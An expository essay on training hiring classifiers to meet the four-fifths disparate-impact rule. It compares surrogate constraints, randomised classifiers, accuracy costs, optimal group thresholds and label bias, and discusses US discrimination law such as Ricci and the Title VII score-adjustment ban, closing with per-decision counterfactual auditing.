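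Their surrogate, the smoothed step, is a ramp with rounded corners. The ramp's corners come from expressions of the form max(t, 0), and the smoothed step replaces each of these with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(t + \sqrt{t^2 + \mu}\right)$$

where μ is a small positive number. The result has a slope everywhere and stays close to 0 or 1 away from the threshold.

The ordinary sigmoid is less accurate there. It counts a score of 2 as 0.88 of an acceptance and a score of −2 as 0.12, which makes the groups look more alike than they are. Suppose every accepted applicant scores 2, every refused applicant scores −2, and the non-protected selection rate is 30%. The classifier would satisfy a sigmoid constraint with τ = 1.25 once the protected rate reached 20.9%, even though the true risk ratio would be 1.44. With μ at 0.01, the smoothed step is within 0.002 of 1 and 0 at these scores.

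Khatti and colleagues' experiments show the same problem. They trained models under a range of values for δ and calculated the ratio of the actual selection rates. Models trained with the smoothed step almost reached the desired limit, while those trained with the sigmoid fell well short. When they multiplied the scores by 50 inside both surrogates, both sets of models matched the limit closely, so the steepness of the surrogate mattered more than its exact formula.

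One method imposes the limit on the risk ratio directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. At each step, the algorithm approximates the loss with a quadratic function and the constraints with linear ones, then finds the best step that satisfies the linear constraints. The developer chooses δ and doesn't have to search for a penalty weight that produces the right ratio. In a comparison with the penalty approach, a heavier penalty sometimes made the disparity worse on one dataset, which made that search awkward.

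The experiments used a neural network with two hidden layers on 26,048 Adult records and a linear model on 16,638 law school records. Women had the favourable label 0.36 times as often as men in Adult, and the less successful racial group had it 0.78 times as often as the other group in the law school data. The constraint began to affect training at about these values of δ. At δ = 0.8, both models met the limit on their actual decisions. These results are for the training records, but Khatti and colleagues report similar results on test data.

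On a laptop, training the Adult network took an average of 6.3 hours with the smoothed step, compared with 3.6 hours with the sigmoid and 2.5 hours with the covariance constraint. Since the steep sigmoid also matched the limit, the smoothed step may not be worth the extra time. The method also has less support from theory than from experiments, because the paper's bound doesn't cover the ratio.

### Comparing the guarantees and the tests

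| Method | Suitable models | What the theory limits | Test closest to the four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp with repeated solving | Linear | Expected rates under random decisions, on training records | Ratio of selection rates for a range of κ, Adult |
| Proxy-Lagrangian | Any model trained by gradient descent, but with stronger proofs for convex problems | Expected true violation on training records | Ratio of 0.95 among high earners, Adult |
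| Weighted classification | Any whose learning program accepts weights | Expected true violation on training records, if the program solves each problem well | Ratio of 0.8 using Fairlearn, student grades |
| Smoothed step with a hard limit | Linear models and neural networks | Difference in selection rates, if no score is near the threshold | Two-sided ratio of up to 0.9, Adult and law school |

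The tests used different models, groups and limits, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. The choice may depend on the learning program a developer already uses. Weighted classification suits decision trees, for example. For a neural network, the best-supported options are a steep surrogate and the simpler procedure that Cotter and colleagues recommend. Their procedure uses a hinge to update the parameters, sets the multipliers from the true rates, and keeps the best saved model.

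Choosing the best saved model requires a rule, because the most accurate model often has the largest violation. Cotter and colleagues rank the models once by loss and once by their largest violation, and give each model the worse of its two ranks. They then choose the model whose worse rank is closest to first. An employer that must keep the risk ratio within 1.25 could instead discard every model over the limit and take the most accurate of the rest.

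### Should chance decide who is accepted?

Cotter and colleagues give three reasons to avoid randomised classifiers: they take more memory, their randomness makes them harder to test and debug, and a random decision may feel less fair to the person concerned. Two applicants with the same qualifications could get different answers, and an honest employer would have to attribute the difference to chance. A refused applicant could also apply again with the same facts and succeed.

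One reply is that the draw may affect few applicants. In the mixture of models A and B, A accepts 90 protected and 300 non-protected applicants, while B accepts 120 and 275. Suppose B accepts everyone in the protected group whom A accepts, and A accepts everyone in the non-protected group whom B accepts. The models then differ on only 55 of the 1,500 applicants. The 30 protected ones each have a 75% chance of acceptance, and the 25 non-protected ones each have a 25% chance. The draw decides more outcomes when the models differ on more applicants.

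Goh and colleagues reply that random predictions are more familiar than they seem, since logistic regression also produces a probability for each person. That is a weak defence of random decisions, because a bank that estimates a 70% chance of repayment doesn't normally decide at random whether to lend.

There is a better argument for randomising when many people look identical to the classifier. Suppose an employer needs to accept 30 more protected applicants, and the next 100 in line all have the same profile. A deterministic rule based on that profile must accept all 100 or none. A lottery can give each of the 100 a 30% chance and accept about 30. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) proves that, on measures of overall performance, a randomised classifier can do better than any deterministic one when many people share the same estimated probability of a positive label.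 The best randomised classifier then needs only one threshold, with a random draw for people exactly on it.

An employer can also make the draw once and keep the result. If a fixed rule converts each profile into a number that looks random, the same profile always gets the same answer, and reapplying with the same facts doesn't help. But a tiny change in the profile can produce a completely different number. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) criticises an earlier construction because it typically gave similar people very different predictions. It looks for deterministic classifiers that preserve the overall rates while treating similar people similarly. With such classifiers, applicants would also gain less from small, strategic changes to their applications.

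Other conversions are simpler but may break the limit. Cotter and colleagues suggest a vote among the models in a mixture, weighted by their probabilities. With two models, this selects the more probable one. In the example, it selects B, which meets the limit but has an error rate of 19% instead of 18%. If A had been more probable, the vote would have selected a classifier with a risk ratio of 1.67.

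*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) fixes the multiplier at its final value and trains one more classifier with the resulting costs. According to the paper, this can reduce accuracy or slightly violate the constraint. If models A and B were the only ones available, the final multiplier would be about 0.4, where their total costs are equal, so the extra round could return either one.

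Across their seven datasets, Cotter and colleagues found that the best saved model usually did about as well as the mixture, although only the mixture has a guarantee. A developer can therefore start with the best saved model, measure its ratio on held-out records, and consider a mixture only if no single model meets the limit with acceptable accuracy.

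## What does enforcing the ratio cost in accuracy?

A perfect classifier has the same ratio as the labels, so if the groups' shares of positive labels differ by more than the limit allows, a classifier can meet the limit only by making mistakes.

Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 non-protected applicants in the running example, and 90 of the 500 protected ones, are good recruits. A perfect classifier accepts exactly these applicants and has a disparate-impact ratio of 0.6. To reach 0.8, the employer could also accept 30 protected applicants who are poor recruits, which makes 2% of all 1,500 decisions wrong. It could instead refuse 75 good non-protected applicants, which makes 5% wrong. Accepting a protected applicant lowers b − τa by more than refusing a non-protected one does, so no classifier can reach 0.8 with fewer than 30 mistakes.

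In general, let a and b be the shares of the protected and non-protected groups with a positive label, and p the non-protected share of all applicants. If b is above τa, the smallest possible share of wrong decisions is

$$(b - \tau a)\,\min\left(p,\ \frac{1-p}{\tau}\right)$$

At τ = 1.25, extra acceptances are the cheaper option unless protected applicants make up more than about 56% of the pool.

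The overall error rate is 2%, but all 30 mistakes are among the 120 protected applicants who get in, so a quarter of those recruits are poor. If the employer has exactly 390 places, the error rate rises to 2.9%, because it must replace 22 good non-protected applicants with 22 poor protected ones, which makes 44 wrong decisions.

The next table shows the fewest mistakes needed at different limits, first for the running example and then with the group sizes reversed.

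| Required disparate-impact ratio | 500 protected, 1,000 non-protected | 1,000 protected, 500 non-protected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 15 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 60 | 60 |

With the sizes reversed, refusing good non-protected applicants loses less accuracy, and each step towards equality loses less than the one before. This can't happen with a limit on the risk difference. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove that each further reduction in the difference reduces accuracy by at least as much as the last. Menon and Williamson have a similar result and warn that it does not carry over to the ratio. A developer therefore can't assume that a loose limit on the ratio achieves most of the improvement with a small part of the accuracy loss.

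### The most accurate rule within the limit

Real classifiers can't predict most people's labels with certainty, so a constraint reduces accuracy less than these counts suggest. Let q be the probability that a person's true label is positive, given all the classifier's inputs, including the person's group. Accepting the person is a mistake with probability 1 − q, and refusing them is a mistake with probability q. Accepting rather than refusing them therefore changes the expected number of mistakes by 1 − 2q, so without a constraint the most accurate rule accepts everyone whose q is above 1/2.

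With a constraint, the aim is to minimise the error rate plus λ(b − τa). In the population form of the constraint, accepting a non-protected person has a weight of 1/p and accepting a protected person a weight of −τ/(1 − p). Accepting a non-protected person lowers the total when 1 − 2q + λ/p is negative, and accepting a protected person does so when 1 − 2q − λτ/(1 − p) is negative. The best rule is therefore to accept when

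$$q > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2p} \quad \text{(non-protected)}, \qquad q > \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\lambda\tau}{2(1-p)} \quad \text{(protected)}$$

If the unconstrained rule already meets the limit, λ is zero. Otherwise λ rises until b equals τa.

In the running example, the thresholds are 0.5 + 0.75λ for non-protected applicants and 0.5 − 1.875λ for protected applicants, so the protected group's threshold moves 2.5 times as far. Suppose the unconstrained rule accepts 300 non-protected and 90 protected applicants, and the right value of λ is 0.08. The thresholds are then 0.56 and 0.35. Suppose also that 15 non-protected applicants have a q between 0.50 and 0.56, and 24 protected applicants have a q between 0.35 and 0.50, with each group evenly spread over its range. The constrained rule rejects those 15 and accepts those 24. The selection rates become 28.5% and 22.8%, a risk ratio of exactly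 1.25.

Everyone else gets the same decision as before. The 24 newly accepted applicants have an average q of 0.425, so each adds 0.15 expected mistakes, or 3.6 in total. The 15 newly refused applicants have an average q of 0.53 and add 0.9 in total. The constraint adds 4.5 expected mistakes in 1,500 decisions, which lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Accepting 30 more protected applicants without changing decisions for the other group would add about 5.6 expected mistakes if applicants were spread just as densely at lower values of q.

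The two thresholds are balanced because moving either one slightly further adds the same number of expected mistakes per unit of reduction in b − τa. At 0.35, accepting one more protected applicant adds 0.30 expected mistakes and lowers b − τa by 0.0025. At 0.56, refusing one more non-protected applicant adds 0.12 expected mistakes and lowers b − τa by 0.001. Both rates are 120 mistakes per unit. If they differed, the employer could make fewer mistakes for the same b − τa by moving one threshold a little further and the other back.

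The result can look odd to the people concerned, because a protected applicant with a 40% chance of being a good recruit is accepted while a non-protected applicant with a 55% chance is rejected. The next section discusses whether the law allows an employer to use separate thresholds.

The general form of the rule comes from Menon and Williamson, who published it in *The cost of fairness in binary classification* (2018). They also let one kind of mistake be worse than the other, which replaces 1/2 with a different starting threshold. Zeng and colleagues later derived explicit thresholds for any constraint that is a weighted sum of decisions, as b − τa is. They used the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics about finding the most powerful test with a fixed rate of false alarms. (One of their corollaries prints the thresholds for selection rates without the 2 in the denominator. A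 developer who finds λ with the formula given beneath it, which has the 2, would shift both thresholds twice as far as necessary.)

Menon and Williamson show that the loss in accuracy is always a sum like the one above, which adds up how far each person whose decision changes was from the original threshold. The loss is small when those people were close to the threshold. It also tends to be small when the facts that predict the label differ from the facts that predict group membership. In their simplest example, each person has a single measurement, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The label is positive if the measurement is above 0, and the person belongs to the sensitive group if it is above some value t. If t is 0, a perfect classifier accepts everyone in the sensitive group and no one else, so any fairness constraint greatly reduces accuracy. As t rises, more people outside the sensitive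 group have positive labels, and the constraint reduces accuracy less.

### When the classifier may not use membership

An employer may know applicants' groups in its training records but be unable to use them in decisions. The best rule then depends on η(x), the probability that a person with profile x is non-protected:

$$q(x) > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\frac{\eta(x)}{p} - \tau\,\frac{1-\eta(x)}{1-p}\right)$$

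Here q(x) is the probability of a positive label given the profile alone. For any λ, the threshold is an average of the two group thresholds, weighted by the person's chance of belonging to each group. At λ = 0.08, the threshold is 0.539 for a profile with a 90% chance of being non-protected and 0.434 for one with a 40% chance. The threshold is 1/2 for a profile with a 71.4% chance of being non-protected.

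This rule helps or harms applicants depending on which group they resemble. Compared with having no constraint, it raises the threshold for a protected applicant whose school and hobbies are typical of the other group, and lowers it for a non-protected applicant whose profile is common among protected applicants.

Without membership, each changed decision also lowers b − τa by less. Accepting 100 people with a profile that is 40% non-protected adds 60 protected and 40 non-protected acceptances. This lowers b − τa by 0.11, or 0.0011 per person, compared with 0.0025 for an acceptance known to be protected. The best rule without membership cannot be more accurate than the best rule with it, because a classifier that is given membership can ignore it.

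Limited data can reduce accuracy further. Hou and Zhang compare classifiers with and without access to group membership when the number of records is finite, using equalised opportunity as their main case. Without access, the classifier must estimate who belongs to which group, and mistakes in those estimates cause extra errors that no algorithm can avoid. If the fairness limit is too strict for the amount of data, the remaining error may be so large that the classifier is of little use.

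### Several groups at once

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) extends the rule to any number of groups, such as every combination of race and sex. It handles a ratio directly, but this "mean ratio" divides each group's selection rate by the rate for all applicants, as Fairlearn does, so a minimum of 0.8 is looser than the four-fifths rule in the running example. The paper applies the same minimum to refusal rates, which stops any group's selection rate from rising too far above the overall rate.

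Their formula looks complicated because it covers several fairness measures, but for selection rates it simplifies a good deal. Suppose that just one group, with a share s of all applicants, is below the minimum δ. Its threshold changes by

$$-\frac{\nu}{s} + \delta\nu$$

where ν is a positive number that plays the part of λ. Every other group's threshold rises by δν, whatever its size. With δ = 0.8 and ν = 0.02, the threshold for a group that makes up 10% of applicants falls from 0.5 to 0.316, while the others rise to 0.516. For a group that makes up 30%, it would fall only to 0.449. The threshold for a small group moves further because the overall error rate gives less weight to mistakes about its members. If the classifier can't use membership, each person's threshold is again an average of the group thresholds, weighted by the probabilities of membership.

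Yang and colleagues tested two forms of the method on Adult and COMPAS. One adjusts the probabilities after training, and the other trains a classifier that penalizes errors differently for different people. The published version, Yang, Huang and Chang (2026), compares both with three existing methods under limits on differences between groups. Their method had the better trade-off between accuracy and fairness in most cases, particularly when the classifier did not use group membership.

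There is less evidence on the ratio. Yang and colleagues tested it only on COMPAS and only against unconstrained classifiers. Both versions raised the ratio, but they plot the results as curves and give no figures for the loss of accuracy. They say they left out competing methods because none supports the mean ratio, but one of those methods, Fairlearn's weighted classification, does, so they could have compared against it directly.

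Their results for a different measure, the gap in false positive rates, give some idea of how much accuracy might fall. On Adult, they reduced this gap from 0.058 to less than 0.01, and accuracy fell from 87.2% to about 86.1%. Limiting the ratio of selection rates could affect accuracy quite differently on the same data, since women there have the positive label only about a third as often as men.

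### Setting the thresholds after training

These rules suggest a simpler procedure than constrained training. A developer trains an ordinary model to estimate q, then looks for the λ at which the thresholds meet the limit. If membership is unavailable when decisions are made, the developer trains a second model to estimate η(x). Neither model needs retraining when λ or τ changes. Zeng and colleagues prove that the disparity never rises as λ increases, so the developer can find the right value quickly by repeatedly halving an interval. At each step the developer counts actual decisions, which avoids the surrogate problem.

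When many people share the same q, the best rule may again need to decide some cases at random. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) proves that, in a broad range of settings, the best rule still uses one threshold per group and randomizes only for people exactly at their group's threshold.

In theory, constraining the training can't improve on this if the estimates of q are perfect. Zeng and colleagues compared three approaches on simulated data, with 10,000 records for training and 5,000 for testing. One resampled the training records, one changed how heavily mistakes counted during training, and one set thresholds afterwards. At every limit on the difference in selection rates, their average accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. Tightening the limit from 30 percentage points to 10 lowered accuracy from 75.3% to about 73.6%, which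 matched the best possible result. Logistic regression could represent the best rule exactly in this simulation, so the three approaches were likely to perform about equally well.

Tests on real data also favour thresholds. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained more than 11,000 models for 11 tasks on six datasets. In every case, they could reach any of the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness by adjusting the most accurate model after training. They measured fairness as equality of error rates, so their result suggests, but doesn't show, that the same holds for selection rates. Menon and Williamson tested the difference in selection rates, rather than the ratio, on the German credit records. Their method, which combined a logistic regression for the label with one for the group, was generally competitive with Zafar and colleagues' covariance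 constraint and made fewer errors at the strictest fairness limits.

Yang and colleagues found the opposite on COMPAS, where their version that changed the error weights during training often did better than the one that adjusted probabilities afterwards. They had only about 1,300 records for fitting each model, and small samples produce poor probability estimates. If the estimate is 0.2 for protected applicants whose real chance is 0.4, the search will still find thresholds that meet the limit, because the limit is checked by counting decisions. But it will miscalculate how many errors come from changing each group's decisions, and the classifier will make more mistakes than necessary.

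Constrained training also has an advantage when the final classifier must be simple. Suppose an employer may use only one of two tests and can't use group membership. The first test has an error rate of 15% but gives selection rates of 30% and 18%. The second has an error rate of 16%, and both groups do equally well on it. Ordinary training picks the first test. If scores on that test are normally distributed with the same spread in each group, a cut-off meets the four-fifths threshold only if the employer accepts at least about 72% of non-protected applicants and 58% of protected ones. Constrained training would pick the second test and lose one percentage point of accuracy.

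### When the recorded labels are wrong

All these accuracy losses are measured against recorded labels. If past discrimination gave some people in the protected group worse labels than they should have, a decision counted as a mistake may be correct, and the measured loss overstates the true loss.

Suppose that 120 protected applicants in the running example would be good recruits, but the records count only 90 as good because prejudiced supervisors marked down 30 people like them. A classifier that reproduces the records perfectly has a measured error rate of zero but wrongly refuses 30 good applicants. A classifier that accepts all 120 has a disparate-impact ratio of 0.8 and makes no real mistakes, but its measured error rate is 2%.

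The constraint fixes how many more protected applicants are accepted, but it doesn't determine which ones. If the employer picks 30 at random from the 410 with poor labels, it will find only about two of the good recruits whom the supervisors marked down. It will make about 56 real mistakes, compared with 30 if it had followed the records. The constrained classifier does no worse than the records only if at least half of the new acceptances are good recruits.

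Whether that happens depends on how the labels went wrong. Suppose supervisors record a quarter of good protected recruits as bad, regardless of their other qualities. Every protected applicant's recorded probability is then three quarters of the true one. A true probability of 0.5 is recorded as 0.375, so the most accurate rule has a lower threshold for protected applicants even without a fairness constraint. In the earlier example with thresholds of 0.35 and 0.56, the 24 newly accepted applicants would have an average true probability of about 0.57, and accepting them would prevent 3.2 expected mistakes. Refusing the 15 non-protected applicants would still add 0.9. Real mistakes would therefore fall by 2.3, although mistakes measured against the recorded labels would rise by 4.5.

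If the supervisors marked down only the strongest protected recruits, out of rivalry, lowering the threshold might let in mostly weak applicants. The model could have learned to associate the strong applicants' profiles with failure, so lowering the threshold slightly wouldn't let them in.

The argument also doesn't support four-fifths in particular. If the true rates are 18% and 30%, the measured loss of accuracy is real. If the true rates are equal, a ratio of 0.8 corrects only part of the error. The recorded labels fit both possibilities equally well, so an employer needs other evidence, such as sales figures that don't depend on a supervisor's opinion or a second assessment by people who don't know the recruit's group. With good evidence about which labels are wrong, the employer can correct them before training, so that the correction applies to the right recruits as well as the right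 number of them.

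## Does meeting the constraint make a classifier fair or lawful?

A classifier can keep the risk ratio within the four-fifths limit without helping the protected group, because the constraint covers only the two selection rates. The table shows four ways to pass at τ = 1.25 with the employer's 500 protected and 1,000 non-protected applicants, and for each way, a further requirement that would rule it out.

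| Classifier | Protected accepted | Non-protected accepted | Risk ratio | Requirement that rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everyone | 500 | 1,000 | 1.00 | A cap on total acceptances |
| Refuses 75 more non-protected applicants | 90 | 225 | 1.25 | A fixed number of acceptances |
| Picks protected applicants at random | 120 | 300 | 1.25 | Similar acceptance rates among good recruits |
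| Accepts few Black women | 120 | 300 | 1.25 | A limit for every combination of attributes |

Accepting everyone helps protected applicants if each acceptance is a job. But if acceptance only leads to an interview, and the employer has 390 jobs, the interviewers decide who is hired. If they hire 90 protected and 300 non-protected applicants, the ratio returns to 1.67.

The second classifier lowers the ratio by rejecting 75 more people without accepting anyone in their place. Requiring exactly 390 acceptances rules out both this classifier and the first, because the employer can then reach the limit only by accepting more protected applicants.

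For the third, suppose that 300 non-protected and 90 protected applicants would be good recruits. The classifier finds all 300 but picks 120 protected applicants by lottery, of whom only about 22 will be good. A good non-protected applicant is certain to get in, while a good protected one has a 24% chance. Equalised opportunity would reveal this difference because it compares acceptance rates among good recruits. Something similar can happen by accident if the training data include too few protected people for the model to tell strong applicants from weak ones. The harm could also last, because about 98 of the 120 protected recruits would fail, and a model trained on those results would associate the group with failure.

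The fourth classifier meets the limit for race and for sex separately:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 80 of 250 (32%) | 40 of 250 (16%) | 120 of 500 (24%) |
| White applicants | 140 of 500 (28%) | 160 of 500 (32%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Total | 220 of 750 (29%) | 200 of 750 (27%) | 420 of 1,500 (28%) |

The disparate-impact ratio is 0.80 for race and 0.91 for sex, but the employer accepts Black women at half the rate of Black men or white women. If the four groups were the same size, both ratios could be 1 even if it accepted no Black women and no white men.

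A separate limit for each combination would catch this, but sampling error makes it hard to apply. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and two age bands make 20 combinations, so a pool of 1,500 people has an average of only 75 in each.

### Is it fair to aim for similar rates?

Suppose the employer closes all these gaps and its labels are accurate, so 30% of non-protected applicants and 18% of protected ones would do the job well. The groups differ because most protected applicants went to underfunded schools. Should the employer still bring the selection rates closer together?

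Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, describes two views of discrimination law that have long divided American lawyers. Supporters of "antisubordination" think it should improve the standing of disadvantaged groups, while supporters of "anticlassification" think it should protect each individual from being treated differently because of race or sex.

The legal scholar Anupam Chander, whom Bent quotes, takes a view close to the first. He argues that the facts on which algorithms train are "deeply suffused with invidious discrimination", and that programs should use protected characteristics to counteract it. Hellman, in *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, argues that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection forbids compounding prior injustice. On this view, an unjust school system has already denied these applicants an education, and the employer adds a second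 loss by rejecting them for lacking one.

This is a good reason not to assume that accurate labels make a classifier fair, but it doesn't directly justify requiring equal selection rates. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group instead. Here, a false positive is a poor recruit whom the employer accepts, and a false negative is a good one whom it rejects. In any group, false positives minus false negatives equals the number accepted minus the number of good recruits. If the employer accepts 300 non-protected applicants and 300 are good, its false positives equal its false negatives. If it accepts 120 protected applicants when only 90 are good, it makes 30 more false positives than false negatives. Meeting the four-fifths limit in this way therefore prevents parity on Hellman's measure. Hellman treats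 a lack of parity as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness itself.

The main objection to equal rates is that some individuals lose out unfairly. With separate thresholds, as in the accuracy example, the employer rejects some non-protected applicants who are more likely to do well than some protected applicants it accepts. The rejected applicants did nothing to cause the difference between the schools. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, whose work Bent discusses, proposed a fairness standard that compares individuals instead of groups and requires similar treatment for people who are similar for the purpose of the decision.

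Group membership is also a rough guide to who suffered the injustice. A protected applicant from an excellent school benefits from the lower threshold, while a non-protected applicant from an underfunded one faces the higher threshold. The employer could instead give extra credit to anyone from an underfunded school. That would follow Hellman's reasoning more closely and treat classmates alike, though it might not bring the ratio down to 1.25.

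Dwork's standard doesn't settle the dispute either, because someone must decide who counts as similar. Two applicants may have the same exam result even though one had half the teaching and would soon overtake the other. Whether they count as similar depends on whether only the result matters or their potential does too.

The case for similar acceptance rates seems strongest when being accepted lets people learn the skill they lack, as with a training place. It is weaker for loans, where lowering the threshold may leave the extra borrowers with debts they can't repay, and for jobs in which a poor recruit endangers other people.

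### *Ricci* and disparate treatment

An employer that meets the four-fifths limit could still lose a disparate-impact case, and the constraint creates a second legal risk. Title VII also forbids disparate treatment, which means treating people worse because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Someone rejected by the constrained classifier could sue for disparate treatment.

The leading case began in 2003, when 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took examinations for promotion. On the lieutenants' examination, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The Black pass rate was therefore 0.54 times the white rate, and the Hispanic pass rate was 0.34 times the white rate. The ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion were all white. The city threw out the results, and white and Hispanic firefighters who would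 probably have been promoted sued.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. It held that an employer may discriminate intentionally to avoid a disparate impact only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The disparity in New Haven was large enough to start a case against the city, but the Court called a statistical disparity alone "far from a strong basis in evidence". The city also needed strong evidence that the examinations were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. It had neither, and the Court held that fear of a lawsuit alone did not justify intentional discrimination.

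An employer that adds a constraint only because it measured a disparate-impact ratio of 0.6 has much the same evidence as New Haven. Bent thinks most employers would struggle to find more evidence than that. If the unconstrained classifier predicts performance well, the employer could probably defend it as a business necessity, so it has no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact suit. The employer could argue that the constrained classifier is the equally valid alternative, but Bent doubts a less accurate classifier would qualify.

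That doubt is weaker when the loss of accuracy is tiny. In the accuracy example, the constraint adds 4.5 expected mistakes in 1,500 decisions, which would be hard to detect in a validation study. A court might reasonably treat two such classifiers as equally valid, but *Ricci* doesn't set a limit on how much their accuracy can differ.

The decision leaves employers more freedom before a selection process begins, when they may consider how to design a test that gives people of every race a fair opportunity. Bent asks whether this freedom could cover a ratio constraint. A program could try a race-neutral selection method, check it against the four-fifths rule, reject it if it fails and move on to the next best. Constrained training might be a very fast version of this. But Bent warns that the comparison could easily lead a court to think of quotas.

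### Separate thresholds or group data only in training?

Separate thresholds carry the greatest legal risk. A 1991 amendment to Title VII bans employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-off scores on "employment related tests" on the basis of race or sex. Congress was reacting to the Labor Department's practice of ranking people within their own racial group on a general aptitude test. In Bent's example, a raw score of 300 might put a white candidate at the 45th percentile and a Black candidate at the 83rd.

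Bent argues that the ban applies only to tests, not to classifiers that draw on other records. On this reading, an employer with a valid affirmative action plan could require a grade average of 3.0 from white applicants and 2.75 from minority applicants. Kim agrees in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that a classifier based on résumés might fall outside the ban. A classifier that adds points for experience to a test result would be harder to defend.

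Kim thinks that many uses of race in building a model are lawful, but that using race to produce proportional outcomes "likely" violates discrimination law, even where the ban does not apply, because courts object to quotas. Kim applies this to targets with some leeway too, such as 17% to 23% for a group that makes up 20% of the population. A four-fifths limit looks much like such a target.

The alternative is to use group membership in training but not in decisions. The finished classifier then applies one rule to everyone, and changing an applicant's recorded race would not change the result. Kim reports that several scholars regard this as a way to reduce bias without disparate treatment. *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* similarly argues that a public body's policy is constitutional if it is neutral on its face and aims to increase racial diversity, because such a policy involves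 no intent to harm. Texas's university admissions plan, which Bent mentions, is one such policy. It admits anyone in the top tenth of their school class.

Kim objects to drawing a legal line between using race in training and using it in the finished model, because a designer could use racial data in training to find close substitutes for race and exclude Black applicants through them. That would plainly be unlawful, even if the finished model never used race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* adds that people who want to remove such substitutes, or proxies, disagree about what counts as one.

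The mathematics supports Kim's objection. The most accurate rule that does not use group membership averages the two groups' thresholds, weighted by how likely the person is to belong to each group. If profiles reveal membership almost perfectly, this rule is nearly the same as applying a separate threshold to each group.

Kim gives more weight to the designer's reasons than to the stage at which race enters. Removing supervisors' ratings because they undervalue equally productive Black employees should cause no legal difficulty. Automatically removing features until the disparity falls below a limit is legally much less certain. Kim even defends some uses of race at decision time. Suppose talented students in one group tend to study engineering and those in another tend to study finance. A model that uses group membership can account for this difference, which makes it more accurate without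 pushing the selection rates towards any target. Hellman, in the article on measuring fairness, likewise argues that the law restricts such uses less than many designers assume.

Bent and Kim also disagree about how a rejected applicant could prove that the constraint caused the rejection. Bent would remove the constraint, rerun the program and see whether the decision changes. Kim replies that there is no single correct model to compare with. Designers could have chosen other data or features, and removing one person's record from the training data can change a model's decisions. Suppose 60 of 100 models trained without the constraint accept an applicant, and 45 of 100 trained with it do. On Kim's view, the constraint has lowered the applicant's odds, which is not enough to show disparate treatment.

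Kim's reply works less well for a limit on the risk ratio. Kim accepts that the causal link "seems clear" when a designer uses race to secure a fixed level of representation. With separate thresholds, the obvious comparison is the same model with one threshold.

Bent thinks that if a court did find disparate treatment, an employer's best defence would be a voluntary affirmative action plan. Supreme Court decisions from 1979 and 1987 allow such plans to correct a manifest imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs, as long as they don't unnecessarily harm other workers. Bent also relies on EEOC guidelines, which the agency withdrew in July 2026, so this defence is now weaker.

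Public employers must also satisfy the Constitution. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that courts have increasingly rejected numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. They look for a legal justification in cases on government contracting, where, according to Stanford HAI, explicit racial and gender preferences have long been allowed. Kim explains that a public body relying on these cases would have to show that its own past discrimination contributed to the disparity. Bent, Ho and Xiang, and Kim all wrote before 2023, when the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

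More recent developments have mostly raised the risk for employers. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that majority-group plaintiffs don't face a higher standard of proof under Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026 criticises disparate-impact liability for tempting employers to adjust decisions by race, and a ratio constraint does something close to this. Neither the decision nor the opinion deals with training methods, and no court appears to have ruled on a fairness constraint in a hiring classifier.

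State law offers less support than it seemed to a year ago. Colorado had banned "algorithmic discrimination", but the state repealed and replaced its AI Act on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the new version. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a Trump administration proposal against state AI laws still singled out the old ban in July. Civil rights advocates fear that federal policy will make it harder for states to regulate discriminatory AI, according to *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (Brown, 2026).

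### Auditing one decision at a time

Bent's test compares a decision with and without the constraint. An auditor can make a similar comparison by changing an applicant's group, which gives information about individual decisions that a ratio of two rates can't. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, August 2026) proposes a method that replaces an applicant's protected characteristics, and any listed proxies for them, with those of the advantaged group. The method leaves the qualifications unchanged, runs the classifier again and flags the decision if the outcome changes.

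Without access to a commercial hiring system, Barach trained two logistic regressions to audit instead. One used the Adult census records and treated a high predicted income as an acceptance. The other used the COMPAS criminal records and treated a low predicted risk as the favourable outcome. Both models had access to group membership.

On the Adult dataset, the disparate-impact ratio was 0.078 for sex and 0.386 for race. The audit flagged 8.0% of the 14,653 test decisions, but only about 130, or 0.9% of the total, were rejections that became acceptances. The model rejected one of these people with a score of 28.1, which rose to 66.3 when the audit changed sex, race and age group. Someone in that position would have a specific decision to challenge. But the paper's breakdown by characteristic accounts for only 21.5 of the 38 points, possibly because it relies on a simplified linear model.

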